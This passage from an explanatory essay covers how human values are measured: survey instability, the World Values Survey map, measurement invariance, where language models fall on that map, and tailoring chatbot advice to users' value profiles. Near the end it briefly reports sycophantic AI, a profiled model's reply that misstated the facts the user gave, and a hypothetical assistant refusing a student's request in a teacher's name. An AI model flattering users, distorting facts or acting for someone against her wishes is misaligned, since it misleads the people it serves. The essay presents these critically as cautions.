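Some wordings also leave people unsure whose opinion they are supposed to give. Yao and colleagues had everyone answer once for themselves and once for what their community expects, and the two sets of priorities were similar but not the same. On the question about avoiding the spotlight, one participant in Singapore put modesty first for the community and the reward of achievement first for themselves. If a survey asked only whether it is right to seek attention, this person could give either answer. Several participants in the study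 by Keswani and colleagues similarly confused how they themselves decide with what policy they would recommend to a hospital.

### Noise, learning or construction

Tom's two answers have at least three possible explanations. He may have a fixed view that he sometimes reports wrongly, he may have learned something between Monday and Thursday, or he may have formed a view only when asked. Each would produce a different pattern of answers and calls for a different response.

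| Reading | What repeated questions should show | What a designer should do |
|---|---|---|
| Noise: a fixed value, reported with errors | Answers scatter around the same choice, mostly on close calls, with no trend | Ask several times, combine the answers and state the remaining error |
| Learning: reflection or information changes the person's view | Answers move after new reasons or facts, and then settle | Give people information and time, use the later answer and ask again when circumstances change |
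| Construction: the person forms a view in response to the question | Answers shift with the wording, the options or the order | Vary the question, rely on what stays the same and give other reasons for the rest |

The noise reading explains why answers vary most on close calls. The choice model in the previous section already assumes this, since it predicts that people will choose a patient whose score is 1.8 higher 86% of the time, and one whose score is 4.6 higher 99% of the time. If the noise reading is right, repeating a question helps identify a person's usual choice. For someone who makes her usual choice 86% of the time, the majority of three answers will match it about 95% of the time, and the majority of five about 98%. But for someone who chooses Patient A only 55% of the time, the majority of three will favor Patient A just 57% of the time. Such a person may be indifferent, which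 Boerstler and colleagues consider a possible explanation for some of the instability they found.

In Keswani and colleagues' interviews, the changes of opinion look more like learning, because people made them as they thought of new reasons. If so, designers should let people hear reasons and reflect before recording their answers. (Whether these considered judgements deserve more moral weight is a separate question.) But a later answer is not always better, since someone may change his mind because he is tired or because the interviewer seemed to expect it. A designer should at least show people both answers and ask which they stand by.

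The stability score does not distinguish learning from noise. A person who chose Patient A in the first five sessions and Patient B in the last five gets 50%, as does a person who alternated throughout. The order of the answers would distinguish the two. Repeating questions within a session also helps, as in the larger of Boerstler and colleagues' studies and in *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), where six kidney cases appear twice in every session. If two answers given minutes apart differ as often as two given a week apart, the passage of time does not explain the differences.

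On the construction reading, people have no hidden number for better surveys to find. The interviews offer some support for this. One participant, torn between two patients, settled on years of life in what the participant called "a spot of indecisiveness", and another decided that everything else cancelled out and went by time on the waiting list. Both could have chosen another feature on another day. The construction reading is also consistent with answers being 99% stable on the easy pairs. In those pairs, nearly every feature that people care about favours the same patient, so anyone would reach the same answer whichever feature came to mind.

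The easy pairs therefore show that people agree, week after week, that more years of life and more dependants are reasons to give someone a kidney. They do not show that people have a stable view of how much each feature is worth. Answers about that could vary because of random error or because people construct their view as they answer. Researchers could tell these explanations apart by rephrasing the question, because random errors would not all move in the same direction when the wording changes.

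A designer often has to decide before anyone has run that experiment. A single survey may be enough if a system needs only the direction or rough order of people's priorities, as Freedman and colleagues' kidney algorithm did for breaking ties. Boerstler and colleagues also accept one-off surveys where people's preferences are clear or mistakes would do little harm, but not for deciding who gets a kidney.

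The danger is greatest where answers are almost evenly divided. In Tom's pair, Patient A received 52.9% of the choices, and with only 52 people the sampling error is about five percentage points. An algorithm that followed this majority would give the kidney to the patient like A every time, even though nearly half the choices favored the other patient. Many people chose the same patient almost every time they saw the pair, so much of the split reflects consistent disagreement between people. Those who wavered may not mind which patient gets the kidney, but the decision still matters to the patients. In a case like this, drawing lots would fit the answers better than always favoring one patient.

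## Describing whole populations and comparing them

Questioning Tom repeatedly tells researchers only about Tom, but a company whose chatbot has users in sixty countries wants to know what matters to people in all of them. It can't ask everyone, so it has to survey a sample or use existing survey results. Either way, it assumes that the people who answered resemble those who didn't, and that an answer means the same in Jakarta as in Stockholm.

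### The World Values Survey

The American political scientist Ronald Inglehart started the World Values Survey in 1981. It has covered more than 120 countries, and its eighth wave of interviews began in January 2024, according to *World Values Survey (WVS)* from the University of Michigan's Center for Political Studies. Researchers interview new people in each wave, so the survey can show changes in a country but not in any individual.

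The seventh wave of the World Values Survey ran from 2017 to 2022. Its target population in each country was adults who had lived there in private households for six months, whatever their citizenship, which excludes people in prisons, barracks and care homes. Most countries needed an effective sample of 1,200, very small ones 1,000, and large, diverse ones such as China 1,500. An effective sample of 1,200 is as precise as a simple random sample of 1,200 people, with a margin of error of about three percentage points. Interviewers usually visit several homes in one neighbourhood, where people tend to think alike, so they need more than 1,200 interviews to reach this precision.

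Samples rarely match the population exactly. WVS Indonesia's *The World Values Survey* reports an eighth-wave sample of 2,306 people, including 1,370 women and 928 men. If half of Indonesian adults are women, researchers can correct the imbalance by counting each woman as 0.84 of a person and each man as 1.24. This reduces precision only slightly, since the weighted sample is about as informative as 2,210 people with equal weights. But researchers have to assume that the men who took part answered as the missing men would have.

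Interviewers mostly read the questions aloud in people's homes, but some countries used websites, telephones or the post. A man whose family is listening might tell an interviewer that God is very important to him, but choose a lower number on a website. Some of the difference between two countries' answers may therefore come from how the survey was conducted.

The questions take several forms. Respondents say how far they agree that men should have more right to a job than women when jobs are scarce. They rate acts such as abortion from 1 (never justifiable) to 10 (always justifiable), and pick up to five qualities, from a list of eleven, that children should learn. They also say whether they have ever signed a petition.

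### Two axes for a hundred countries

Inglehart and the political scientist Christian Welzel summarised these answers in a map with two axes. *Inglehart–Welzel Cultural Map*, by Vivid Maps, explains that they used factor analysis on ten indicators. Factor analysis estimates a few unobserved dimensions that would explain why some answers rise and fall together. It gives each indicator a weight on each dimension, and a country's position is the average of its respondents' weighted scores. The table shows the answers that move a country towards the traditional end of the vertical axis or the survival end of the horizontal one.

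| Traditional, as opposed to secular-rational | Survival, as opposed to self-expression |
|---|---|
| God is very important in the respondent's life | Economic and physical security come before free speech and having a say |
| Children should learn obedience and faith rather than independence and determination | The respondent is not very happy |
| Abortion is never justifiable | Homosexuality is never justifiable |
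| The respondent is very proud of their nationality | The respondent has not signed a petition and would not |
| More respect for authority would be good | One must be very careful about trusting people |

Researchers name the axes after the program calculates the weights, so descriptions of the horizontal axis vary. The Institute for Futures Studies' *World Values Survey* describes it as running from survival to quality of life, trust and self-realisation. According to the World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023), it shows how independent people are of obligations to their kin when they plan their lives, although none of the axis's five indicators mentions relatives.

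The indicators also mix things that the first section kept apart. A view on abortion is a moral judgement, signing a petition is behaviour, and trust is a belief about other people. Values probably influence most of these, but a country's position on the map does not directly measure what its people find important. It also gives little information about any one person, because the ten indicators correlate far more strongly across countries than among people within a country.

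Countries have kept much the same relative positions since the 1980s, but many have moved towards secular and self-expressive values as they grew richer and better educated. The World Values Survey calls this shift an "emancipatory moral progression". The interviews can show that people's answers changed, but whether the change is moral progress is an ethical question.

### When equal values produce unequal answers

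Comparing countries requires measurement invariance, the condition that a questionnaire works the same way in each. Researchers express it with an equation for a person's answer to one question:

answer = intercept + loading × value + error

The loading is how much the answer rises when the person's value rises by one point. The intercept is the expected answer from someone whose value is zero, and the error is everything else that affects the answer, such as a mistake or a passing mood.

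Suppose people in two countries care equally about tradition, with a true value of 3, and that the loading is 1 in both. In country B, however, the translator chose a milder word, so people agree more readily. The intercept is 0.5 in A and 1.0 in B. Leaving out the error, which averages zero, the answers are

- country A: 0.5 + 1 × 3 = 3.5
- country B: 1.0 + 1 × 3 = 4.0.

The whole difference comes from the translation, but a newspaper would report that people in B are more traditional. Politeness or a national habit of giving high ratings could produce the same kind of difference.

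Researchers test for three levels of invariance. Configural invariance means that the same questions group together in every country. Metric invariance also requires equal loadings. If the loading were 1 in A but 0.5 in B, two people whose values differed by two points would give answers two points apart in A but only one point apart in B. With equal loadings, researchers can compare how a value relates to other things, such as whether religious people are more traditional than their neighbours in both A and B. The intercepts can differ because an intercept raises everyone's answers within a country by the same amount, which doesn't change the differences between people there. Comparing the two countries' averages also requires equal intercepts, which is called scalar invariance.

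Researchers can't observe people's values directly, so these tests compare answers to several questions about the same value. If A averages 3.5 on each of three questions about tradition and B averages 4.0, 3.5 and 3.5, the first question looks suspect. If B averages 4.0 on all three, the test will treat this as a real difference of half a point, though a translation that made all three questions milder would produce the same scores. Passing the test is therefore good evidence that the scores are comparable, but not proof. Centring people's scores would remove the effect of an answering habit that runs through the whole questionnaire, but not a problem that affects only those three questions.

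Schwartz and Cieciuch tested Schwartz's current questionnaire in 49 groups and found configural and metric invariance for almost all nineteen values. A designer can therefore use it to study whether, in each of two countries, people who value security more also want stricter privacy settings. These results don't justify concluding that people in one country value security more than people in the other, because that would also require scalar invariance.

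The first moral foundations questionnaire did worse. Doğruyol, Alper and Yilmaz (2019), in *The five-factor model of the moral foundations theory is stable across WEIRD and non-WEIRD cultures*, tested its short form in 30 societies. They found the same five foundations, but the loadings differed between Western and other societies, so even correlations are hard to compare. The revised version was reliable in all 19 countries where Atari and colleagues tested it, but this does not establish scalar invariance. Reliability depends on how well answers agree within a country, so it would stay the same if everyone in that country answered half a point higher.

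### A dispute about the map

Alemán and Woods (2016), in *Value Orientations From the World Values Survey*, tested the indices behind the cultural map and two newer ones by Welzel. They concluded that the indices were comparable only among a few rich, established democracies. If so, the map's most striking comparisons, between rich and poor countries, are the least reliable.

Welzel and Inglehart replied the same year in *Misconceptions of Measurement Equivalence*. They argued that the test assumes the wrong kind of measure. A thermometer reading is an effect of temperature, so two thermometers in one room should agree. Welzel and Inglehart regard their indices as more like a cost-of-living index, which combines rents, food prices and fares even though these need not rise together in every city. In *Non-invariance? An Overstated Problem With Misconceived Causes* (2021), Welzel, Brunkert and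 colleagues added a statistical point. If nearly everybody in a country gives homosexuality a 1, the answers hardly vary and so cannot correlate strongly with anything. The question then appears to work badly there, even though people understood it. Welzel and his colleagues would rather judge an index by whether countries' scores correlate with what theory says they should, such as democracy.

Meuleman and colleagues (2022), in *Why Measurement Invariance Is Important in Comparative Research*, answered that statisticians have methods for answers that pile up at one end of a scale, and that checking an index against countries' levels of democracy already assumes that its scores are comparable. The second point seems decisive. Suppose that schooling makes people readier to give tolerant-sounding answers, whatever they think. Countries with more schooling also tend to be more democratic, so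 the index would correlate with democracy even if people's values were the same everywhere. The map's stability doesn't show that the scores are comparable either, because a bias that persisted for forty years could also keep the map stable.

Welzel and his colleagues are right that a combined index can be useful even if its parts don't move together. But each part must still mean the same thing in the places being compared, just as a cost-of-living index fails if one city reports rents by the week and another by the month. A designer should not rely on small gaps on the map, but a large gap probably reflects a real difference, especially where it also shows up in laws and behaviour, or in other kinds of study, such as the Moral Machine.

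### The narrow base of psychology

Most psychological research has had a more basic problem than translation, which is its choice of participants. In *The weirdest people in the world?* (2010), Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan objected that psychologists drew conclusions about human beings from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies. They cited a count of studies in leading journals that found 96% of participants came from Western industrialised countries, which had 12% of the world's population. They also showed that these participants were often unusual. Even an optical illusion in which arrowheads make one of two equal lines look longer is strong for Americans and almost absent for some foragers in the Kalahari.

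A finding from a narrow sample can still hold more widely, as Schwartz's circle of values did in most of the groups he later tested. But researchers can't know in advance whether it will. Even if they recruit more widely, a questionnaire written in one society can leave out what matters most in another. Schwartz's questionnaire, which leaves out spirituality, may have this problem.

### Language models on the same map

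Researchers can use survey answers from many countries to study whose opinions a language model's output resembles. In 2023, Durmus and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic published *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*. They compiled GlobalOpinionQA, a set of 2,556 questions from the World Values Survey and the Pew Research Center's international polls. For each question, they compared the probabilities that a model gave to the possible answers with the shares of people in each country who chose them. The model's answers were most similar to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. Instructing the model to answer as someone from a particular country made its answers more similar to those of people there, though they sometimes reflected stereotypes. Asking in another language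 did not reliably make its answers more similar to those of people who speak that language.

*Which Humans?*, from the same year, is by a Harvard team that included Mohammad Atari and Joseph Henrich, one of the psychologists who raised the objection to narrow samples. They found that the more a country differed culturally from the United States, the less a GPT model's answers resembled those of its people, with a correlation of −0.70. MacAndrew (2026), in *AI may sound human...but whose values does it reflect?*, summarises this as the model being closest to Western societies. Tao and colleagues later placed five GPT models on a map of 107 countries and territories, which EurekAlert! reproduces as *ChatGPT cultural values map*. Liu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Cultural Value Alignment Frameworks for Responsible AI Governance*, report that all five gave answers like those of English-speaking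 and Protestant European countries. Telling the later models which country to represent improved the match for 71–81% of countries.

These are old models, but newer ones show a similar pattern. In June 2026, *The Economist* put the survey's questions to 25 leading models, as Il Post reported in *I chatbot sono moderatamente progressisti* (2026). All but one fell in the self-expression half of the map, and two, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Flash, scored higher on self-expression than Sweden. The exception was Talkie, a model trained only on texts from before 1931, which was still less traditional than the countries of Latin America and Africa. On the other axis, DeepSeek was the most secular model, and the GPT models were more secular than Japan, the most secular country, according to Newstream's *The Economist zkoumal hodnoty modelů umělé inteligence*.

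A model that falls further out than Sweden, and so beyond every country on the map, may still answer like millions of people. Sweden's position is an average, and a great many Swedes are further out than that. The result does show that the model is a poor stand-in for the typical person in any country, and a worse one in Nigeria than in Norway.

### Does the position belong to the model or to the test?

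Like a person's answers, a model's can shift with the wording of a question. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) tested three assumptions behind comparisons of models with cultures: that the result does not depend on how the researcher presents the questions, that a model close to a culture on some issues will be close on others, and that instructions can reliably make a model represent a given culture. All three failed in their experiments. Small changes in format could alter a model's apparent culture, so a researcher who tried only one format might mistake an effect of the test for a property of the model.

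The 2026 results for xAI's Grok differed between newspapers. Grok 4.2 was the most conservative model on *The Economist*'s questions. When the *Washington Post* questioned chatbots about American politics, Grok gave left-wing answers 40% of the time and right-wing ones 33%, as Il Post also reports. Both results may be accurate, since the newspapers asked different questions, but a company that read only one would be misled. The language of the questions also matters. *The Economist* asked in English, while a study in 38 languages that Il Post describes found that answers were closer to the local government's position in the languages of countries with less press freedom.

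Researchers disagree about whether a model's varying answers reflect a coherent set of values. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, accept that a single answer is unreliable, so they put 150,000 queries to each of 106 models. They converted these answers, and those of about 95,000 people in the World Values Survey, into scores on Schwartz's ten original values. Each model's answers scattered around its own centre, which Zhang and colleagues take to be the model's values. *How Deployment Context Reshapes Model-Level Preferences and Values* (2026) questions this interpretation. Models learn from sources with different values, such as the unrepresentative users of Reddit, so there is no obvious reason to expect a model to have one coherent outlook.

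Averaging many answers reduces random variation, but not the effect of a format that all the queries share. The general direction of the results is still credible, because separate teams have found a secular, Western lean in different models over several years. A claim about an exact position, such as just beyond Sweden, deserves much less confidence unless the researchers have varied the format and found the same position.

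### Replacing respondents with models

A company may wonder whether it still needs to pay people to answer surveys if a model can answer them. Thousands of simulated answers cost little and arrive within hours. Researchers can test a draft questionnaire on the model and, because it does not get bored, run experiments too long for any volunteer.

*Teaching Values to Machines* (Yehudai, Rozen and Gera, 2026) reports some of the best evidence in favour. The researchers gave seven models short descriptions that each emphasised one of Schwartz's ten values, such as a description of a person who greatly values power and wants status and control over others. The models then completed a 40-portrait version of Schwartz's questionnaire 100 times per prompt. Yehudai and colleagues mapped how the ten values correlated in the simulated population and scored how well the map fitted one from human studies,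 with 100 as a perfect fit.

With equal numbers of each kind of simulated person, the models averaged 79. In one set of human studies, though, up to 53% of people had no dominant value. Using a model without any description to represent this group, and weighting the other kinds by how common they are, raised the average to 83. The simulated people's values were also related to behaviour, such as giving to charity, broadly as human studies have found.

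This is a real achievement, but it is easier than replacing a survey. The program can rotate and stretch one map to fit the other, so even a random arrangement would score above zero. The models were probably also trained on a good deal of writing about Schwartz's theory. A model told to imagine a person who craves power can predict from that instruction how the person would rate a portrait of someone who likes giving orders. Most importantly, the fit measures how values relate to one another, not how many people in Kenya put security first, which is what a company would want to learn from a survey there.

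For that purpose, a simulation has to reproduce people's disagreements. Suppose half a country answers 2 on a ten-point question and the other half answers 8. A simulation in which everybody answers 5 gets the average right, but a designer who trusts it will see consensus where there is none. Liu and colleagues compared more than 20 Chinese and Western models and report that common ways of questioning models produce repetitive answers, and that models under-represent younger people.

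Zhang and colleagues found the same narrowness on a larger scale. Of 21 representative models, 11 varied less in their answers than the least varied national group in the World Values Survey. This comparison is a little unfair, since a model without a description is more like one person answering repeatedly than like a nation. The researchers also measured how far each model was from each country, combining the difference in their average answers with the difference in their spread. The two most dissimilar countries were 0.484 apart, and most models were further than that from even the nearest country. About 92% of the squared distance came from the averages, so giving the models more varied answers would not have closed the gap.

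Developers can reduce both problems by training on real survey data. A language model assigns a probability to each possible answer before producing one, and Liu and colleagues describe a method that adjusts these probabilities to match the share of people in a country who gave each answer. They also cite a collection of 2.9 million responses from more than 400,000 participants in 210 experiments. Training on it made models' predictions 26% closer to the human distribution. But the method needs human answers to train on, so it will tend to work best where surveys already exist. The simulation is hardest to check for the people a designer knows least about, such as a minority whom nobody has surveyed.

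Running more simulations does not correct a model's error either. Suppose 50% of a country's adults would accept a chatbot that reports suspected abuse to the police, but a model's estimate is 60%. A random survey of 1,200 people will usually land within three points of the true figure. Simulating 100,000 people shrinks the margin of error to about 0.3 points, but the estimate is still about 60%, and only a survey of real people would reveal the mistake.

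## Fitting an AI system to one person's values

When a question has no single right answer, some designers want an AI system to answer in light of the user's own priorities. Suppose Anna and Tom each ask a chatbot whether to leave a safe job for a more prestigious one at a company that may not last the year. They could receive the same facts about pay and risk and still reasonably choose differently, so even a perfect national survey would not show what the chatbot should tell Anna. The designers would not tailor answers to factual questions, such as the temperature at which water boils.

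*Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (Poole and Jahanbakhsh, 2026) calls this personalised value alignment. To see how often people ask such questions, Poole and Jahanbakhsh had a language model sort 10,000 opening requests to chatbots. The model classed 92 as requests for advice and found a clash between values in 23 of those, or only about one in 430 of all the requests. However, the count leaves out clashes that arise later in a conversation or during tasks such as planning.

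### Selecting the values that bear on a question

Poole and Jahanbakhsh started with a nationally representative American sample of 959 people who had answered Schwartz's 57-portrait questionnaire. Their answers gave each person a centred score on all nineteen values. Poole and Jahanbakhsh then had language models write 1,501 dilemmas. Each is a short first-person story in which two values from different parts of Schwartz's circle conflict, and it ends with an open request for advice. Other language models checked that the conflict was real and that a reasonable person could take either side.

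When a question comes in, a language model gives each value a relevance of 0, 0.5 or 1. The system multiplies this by the user's centred score and keeps the two values with the highest products. Anna's job offer bears directly on achievement and security, so both have a relevance of 1. It bears partly on benevolence, because longer hours would leave her less time for her father, so benevolence gets 0.5. With her centred scores from earlier, the products are

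- benevolence: 1.1 × 0.5 = 0.55
- achievement: −0.3 × 1 = −0.3
- security: 0.4 × 1 = 0.4.

The system selects benevolence and security and tells the chatbot that Anna values both strongly and achievement less. The chatbot will probably advise her to stay where she is, but it may advise Tom, who puts achievement near the top, to go.

The rule can overstate how strongly a user holds a value. Anna's +0.4 for security falls in a band that Poole and Jahanbakhsh elsewhere label "near average", but the instruction always presents the two selected values as strongly held. Multiplying scores by relevance can also produce the wrong order when scores are negative. Suppose a user scores −0.8 on a value with a relevance of 0.5, and −0.5 on a value with a relevance of 1. The products are −0.4 and −0.5, so the rule selects the first value over the second, even though the first is both less important to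 the user and less relevant to the question. This can happen only when fewer than two relevant values are above the user's own average.

### How far the advice moved

The simplest version of the method puts the selected values in the chatbot's instructions. Two stronger versions also change how the model works. The first, activation steering, adds a fixed pattern of numbers to the model's internal calculations while it writes. The researchers find this pattern by comparing the calculations for answers that express a value with those for answers that do not. The second trains a small set of extra weights for each value on pairs of such answers, using the direct preference optimisation described in the first section.

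Poole and Jahanbakhsh compared these with three baselines on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, using 152 of the most varied profiles and 132 dilemmas they had set aside. A second language model rated how strongly each reply expressed each value. The match in the table is the correlation between the user's ranking of the relevant values and the reply's emphasis on them, where 1 means the same order. A third model rated how well each reply's reasoning supported its advice.

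| What the model received | Match with the user's profile | Logic (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Only the question | 0.13 | 4.00 |
| Age, gender, party and ethnicity | 0.13 | 3.95 |
| All nineteen values | 0.29 | 3.64 |
| Selected values | 0.37 | 3.81 |
| Selected values and activation steering | 0.48 | 3.16 |
| Selected values and extra weights | 0.52 | 3.41 |

The demographic details made practically no difference, which is a good reason not to guess a user's values from her demographic group. Two other models, Qwen3-8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, gave the same result, and the selected values again worked better than the full profile on both. Much of that advantage seems to come from naming which values to give lower priority. When the researchers left out this part of the instruction in a smaller test, the match fell from 0.36 to 0.30, about the same as with the full profile.

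People whose top value was dominance ended with the poorest match, 0.41, compared with 0.61 for people who put nature first. But the dominance group gained more, since it had started at −0.04 and the nature group at 0.24. The smallest gains, 0.31 or 0.32, were among people whose top value was universalism-concern, achievement or self-direction in action, which have little in common. Poole and Jahanbakhsh suspect that power and achievement are harder to express because the model's defaults are cautious and prosocial, in which case the unadjusted chatbot serves ambitious people worst.

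All these figures depend on language models judging other models' replies. The main test is also partly circular, because the researchers instruct a model to express benevolence and then check whether the reply expresses it. Human readers noticed a much smaller change. Fifty-one people rated replies from the simplest version and scored the selected values at 4.62 on a six-point scale, compared with 4.44 for ordinary replies. Their ratings correlated at 0.48 with the model's. They did not rate the two stronger versions for values, so only a model's ratings support the best result in the table. The researchers also told readers to ignore whether they agreed with the advice. A system can evidently shift its emphasis towards a profile, but this experiment could not show whether anyone got better advice.

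### Reading values from what people write

Few users will fill in a questionnaire of 57 portraits before asking for advice about changing jobs, so developers may prefer to infer values from text. Ye and several co-authors developed a method for this called Generative Psychometrics for Values. A language model splits a text into short statements that each reveal how the writer sees something. For every statement, it judges which values are relevant and whether the statement supports or opposes them. The method then combines these judgements into a score for each value. If Anna writes that she told the buyer about the damp and slept better for it, the statement might count towards benevolence. The researchers tried the method on people's blogs and reported that its scores were stable and valid. But bloggers choose their subjects, so the method could miss how much someone cares about her family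 if she never writes about it.

In *AI and My Values*, Yun, Su and Wang (2026) asked people what they thought of an AI's reading of their values. Twenty people in their twenties exchanged messages for about a month with a chatbot called Day. Its instructions described a casual conversation with a good friend and did not mention values. A language model then filled in the 57 portraits on each person's behalf, using only the chats, and gave a reason for every answer.

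The model's scores correlated at about 0.58 with people's own. They matched exactly 30% of the time and came within one point 64% of the time. Two sets of random answers would match exactly 17% of the time and come within one point 44% of the time, so the model had learned something, but not much. When participants compared the two charts without knowing which was which, 15 of the 20 preferred the one from their own questionnaire. The five who preferred the model's chart may have had good reasons. One realised that she had misread some of the survey questions, and another attributed the difference to a habit of choosing middle answers.

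The model sometimes wrongly gave values low scores because participants hadn't mentioned them. It rated one man's concern for his country's security 2 out of 6 because the subject had never come up, whereas he had rated it 5. After reading the model's explanation, he began to think the score was right. Perhaps it was, but a fluent explanation can also talk someone out of a correct answer about himself. Thirteen participants left the study convinced that AI can understand human values, but this is limited evidence that it can, because they had seen persuasive explanations as well as accurate ones.

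Yun and colleagues also had a model answer questions in each person's voice, such as what the wealthy owe to society, and asked that person to rate on a six-point scale how much the answers sounded like them. Answers based on a month of chats averaged between 4.8 and 5.0. Answers based only on the nineteen scores from a twenty-minute questionnaire did nearly as well, averaging between 4.5 and 4.9. Even answers based on random values averaged about 3.5, and some participants said these were nice or general enough to suit anybody.

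### Whether a match helps

Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, tested what kind of match people want. They gave 121 people in the United States and Britain a 21-portrait questionnaire and then eight everyday dilemmas, each between two opposed values. In one, the person must choose between a close friend's birthday party and preparing for a presentation at work. For someone who scores higher on benevolence than on achievement, the researchers took the party to be the decision her values favour. Three AI advisers replied:

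- The fully matched adviser recommended the party, because being there shows that she cares.
- The adviser who matched only her decision recommended the party, because turning up would strengthen her reputation.
- The adviser who matched only her reasons recommended staying at home, because caring for a friend over the years means not overextending herself.

Participants were asked which adviser they would consult about a similar decision. In 40% of cases they chose the one who matched only their reasons, in 31% the one who matched both their reasons and their decision, and in 29% the one who matched only their decision. Park and colleagues suggest that people may value an alternative to their own inclination when it comes with reasons they accept.

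However, participants may have chosen the option they wanted and ignored the reasons. Two of the three advisers recommended the same option, so people who favoured it had two advisers to choose from. If 60% wanted that option and ignored the reasons, the split would be 30%, 30% and 40%, almost exactly what happened. Many participants may have wanted the supposedly opposite option from the start, because questionnaires poorly predict which value a person will put first in a particular situation, as Yao and colleagues found. A fourth adviser, recommending the second option for the other value's reasons, would have helped to settle the matter. The researchers had written such replies but did not show them.

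The result was clearer when participants considered new tasks, such as answering a hostile public comment or screening job applicants, and could refuse all three advisers. They refused all three 12% of the time when the adviser would only be consulted and 38% of the time when it would act for them. Both questions covered the same six tasks, so the difference probably comes from the adviser's role. The choices were hypothetical, but they suggest that many people who would consult a system would not let it act for them.

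Comparing such systems across studies requires a common measure of how well they seem to match their users. *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction* (Hegemann, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) introduces one. The researchers collected 1,429 items from existing questionnaires and cut them to 106 with the help of seven experts. Then 607 people rated these items after watching or reading about an AI system, such as a household robot or a travel adviser. The researchers analysed which answers rose and fell together and kept 15 items in two groups. They dropped two more after collecting answers from 259 new people, leaving 13.

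Eight of the remaining 13 items concern value understanding, such as whether the system can put itself in the user's shoes. The other five concern value manifestation, such as whether the outcome differed from what the user had aimed for. Both scales are reliable, with alphas of 0.89 and 0.91. But the understanding items are all favourable to the system and the manifestation items are all unfavourable, so the two factors may partly reflect the direction of the wording. Researchers could measure this effect by including favourable and unfavourable items in each scale.

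The manifestation items also pick up incompetence. In one comparison, a travel adviser ignored the user's budget and planned a trip to London, Ontario, instead of London, England. Its manifestation score was much lower than that of an adviser that got the trip right, although confusing two cities hardly shows a disagreement about values. Across the scenarios, manifestation correlated at 0.67 with how reliable and competent people thought the system was. Hegemann and colleagues note that they measure perceived alignment, so a system that flatters its users could score very well.

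### Flattery and persuasion

An AI system can match a person's values without just telling her what she wants to hear. If Anna's profile includes honesty, a chatbot that follows the profile should tell her that the ending of her story doesn't work. The chatbot could still flatter her in a subtler way, by giving advice that always confirms that what she already cares about is what matters. Park and colleagues cite a 2026 article in *Science* by Cheng and others, which found that sycophantic AI makes people less inclined to act prosocially and more dependent on it.

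Poole and Jahanbakhsh expect advice that fits a person's values to be more persuasive to that person, whoever is behind it. An insurer that knew Anna's scores could sell her a policy by writing about her father's safety, and sell Tom the same policy as a mark of success. The researchers see no way to remove this risk from the method, because the fit that makes the advice useful also makes it persuasive. They recommend telling users when a system has tailored its content to their values. That would help, although users who know this could still be persuaded.

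### Profiles without consent

Poole and Jahanbakhsh regard informed, revocable consent as a condition of using value profiles. People answering a questionnaire know that they are describing themselves, but they may not realize it when chatting about dinner or a boring job. One participant in Yun and colleagues' study said that Day had seemed like a person while "taking notes" in the background, and 17 of the 20 participants worried about companies using the technology to build value profiles.

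Privacy is not the only reason for the resistance. In four experiments on AI systems that score people's morality, Purcell and Bonnefon (2023, *Humans Feel Too Special for Machines to Score Their Morals*) found that people overestimate how unusual their own moral profile is, expect AI to overlook what is unusual about it, and oppose such scoring for that reason. A finding by Park and colleagues may be related. Participants with the strongest preference for one value over its rival were the most likely to refuse an AI adviser's help. They refused it in 41% of their choices about drafting a message to a friend, compared with 16% for participants with the weakest preferences.

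A convincing explanation of a score can lower someone's resistance to it even when the score is wrong, as happened with the man who began to doubt that he cared about national security. This makes it risky for a developer to try to win people over by showing how accurate the scores are, even if people resist scoring because they overestimate how unusual they are. People also have good reason to object whether or not they are unusual, because an employer could use the score against them and, as Sun and Schwitzgebel argue, no score of a person's overall goodness is likely to be accurate.

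A chatbot can learn that a user puts benevolence before achievement, and advise them accordingly, without judging whether they are a good person. But the same profile could also be used to score them morally. If a questionnaire works nearly as well as a month of a user's messages, developers lose little by asking for the profile openly and letting users see, correct and delete it.

### Values frozen at one moment

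Hegemann and colleagues imagine a university teacher who has always refused requests for thesis extensions because she values consistency. Her AI assistant has a record of her past refusals but not of the values behind them. While she is away, a student asks for an extension after a family emergency, and the assistant politely refuses in her name. She would have granted the extension, because in a case this serious, care for the student matters more to her than the rule.

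A value profile might have helped the student if the teacher's benevolence score was high enough, but it could also have made things worse. The selection rule uses the same benevolence score in every case, and relevance can only be 0, 0.5 or 1, so a request after a bereavement and one after a minor illness could receive the same numbers. The teacher's priorities may also change over the years, perhaps after an emergency of her own, though repeating the questionnaire would account for slow changes. In an unusual case, the assistant would do better to leave the email as a draft and ask her.

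### People who never filled in the form

One of Poole and Jahanbakhsh's dilemmas concerns someone who could take a funded six-month residency to produce a series on street vendors, but who also coordinates twice-weekly medication deliveries for three elderly neighbours and helps a sister with newborn twins. Others could step in at short notice, but some small but real harms could result. The researchers tested the model on this dilemma with and without the profile of a user who strongly prioritises achievement, self-direction and resources. The model advised staying at home when it had no value information, while every version that used the profile advised taking the residency.

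That advice may be good for the user, but some of the harm falls on the neighbours, whose values were not considered. One of the replies also made the choice look easier than it was by claiming that arrangements seemed to be in place for the people who would be left behind, when the user had said nearly the opposite. A single example does not show how often this happens, but a profile that changes the facts as well as their weight gives the user a worse basis for a decision, even by her own standards. A designer should test for this separately by checking whether replies to users with different profiles describe the same risks. There must also be limits on what any user may ask a system to do to others, however strongly she values it.

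### The case for autonomy

Defenders of personalisation can reply that a chatbot without a profile still favours some values over others, and the table shows how loosely its priorities fit most users. In the residency case, the ordinary model put care and dependability first, regardless of whether the user did. If millions of people take advice from the same few models, one ordering of values that nobody chose will nudge them all in the same direction. We would think poorly of a friend who gave everyone identical advice about whether to move abroad. An adult is entitled to run her life by her own priorities, including ambition.

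This argument is convincing for choices that mainly affect the person who makes them, provided that she knows about the profile and can change it. It does not justify profiles that a company builds in secret. It also does not justify acting on a profile without asking, because autonomy includes the freedom to change one's mind. The participants who would consult an AI adviser but not let it act seem to be about right.

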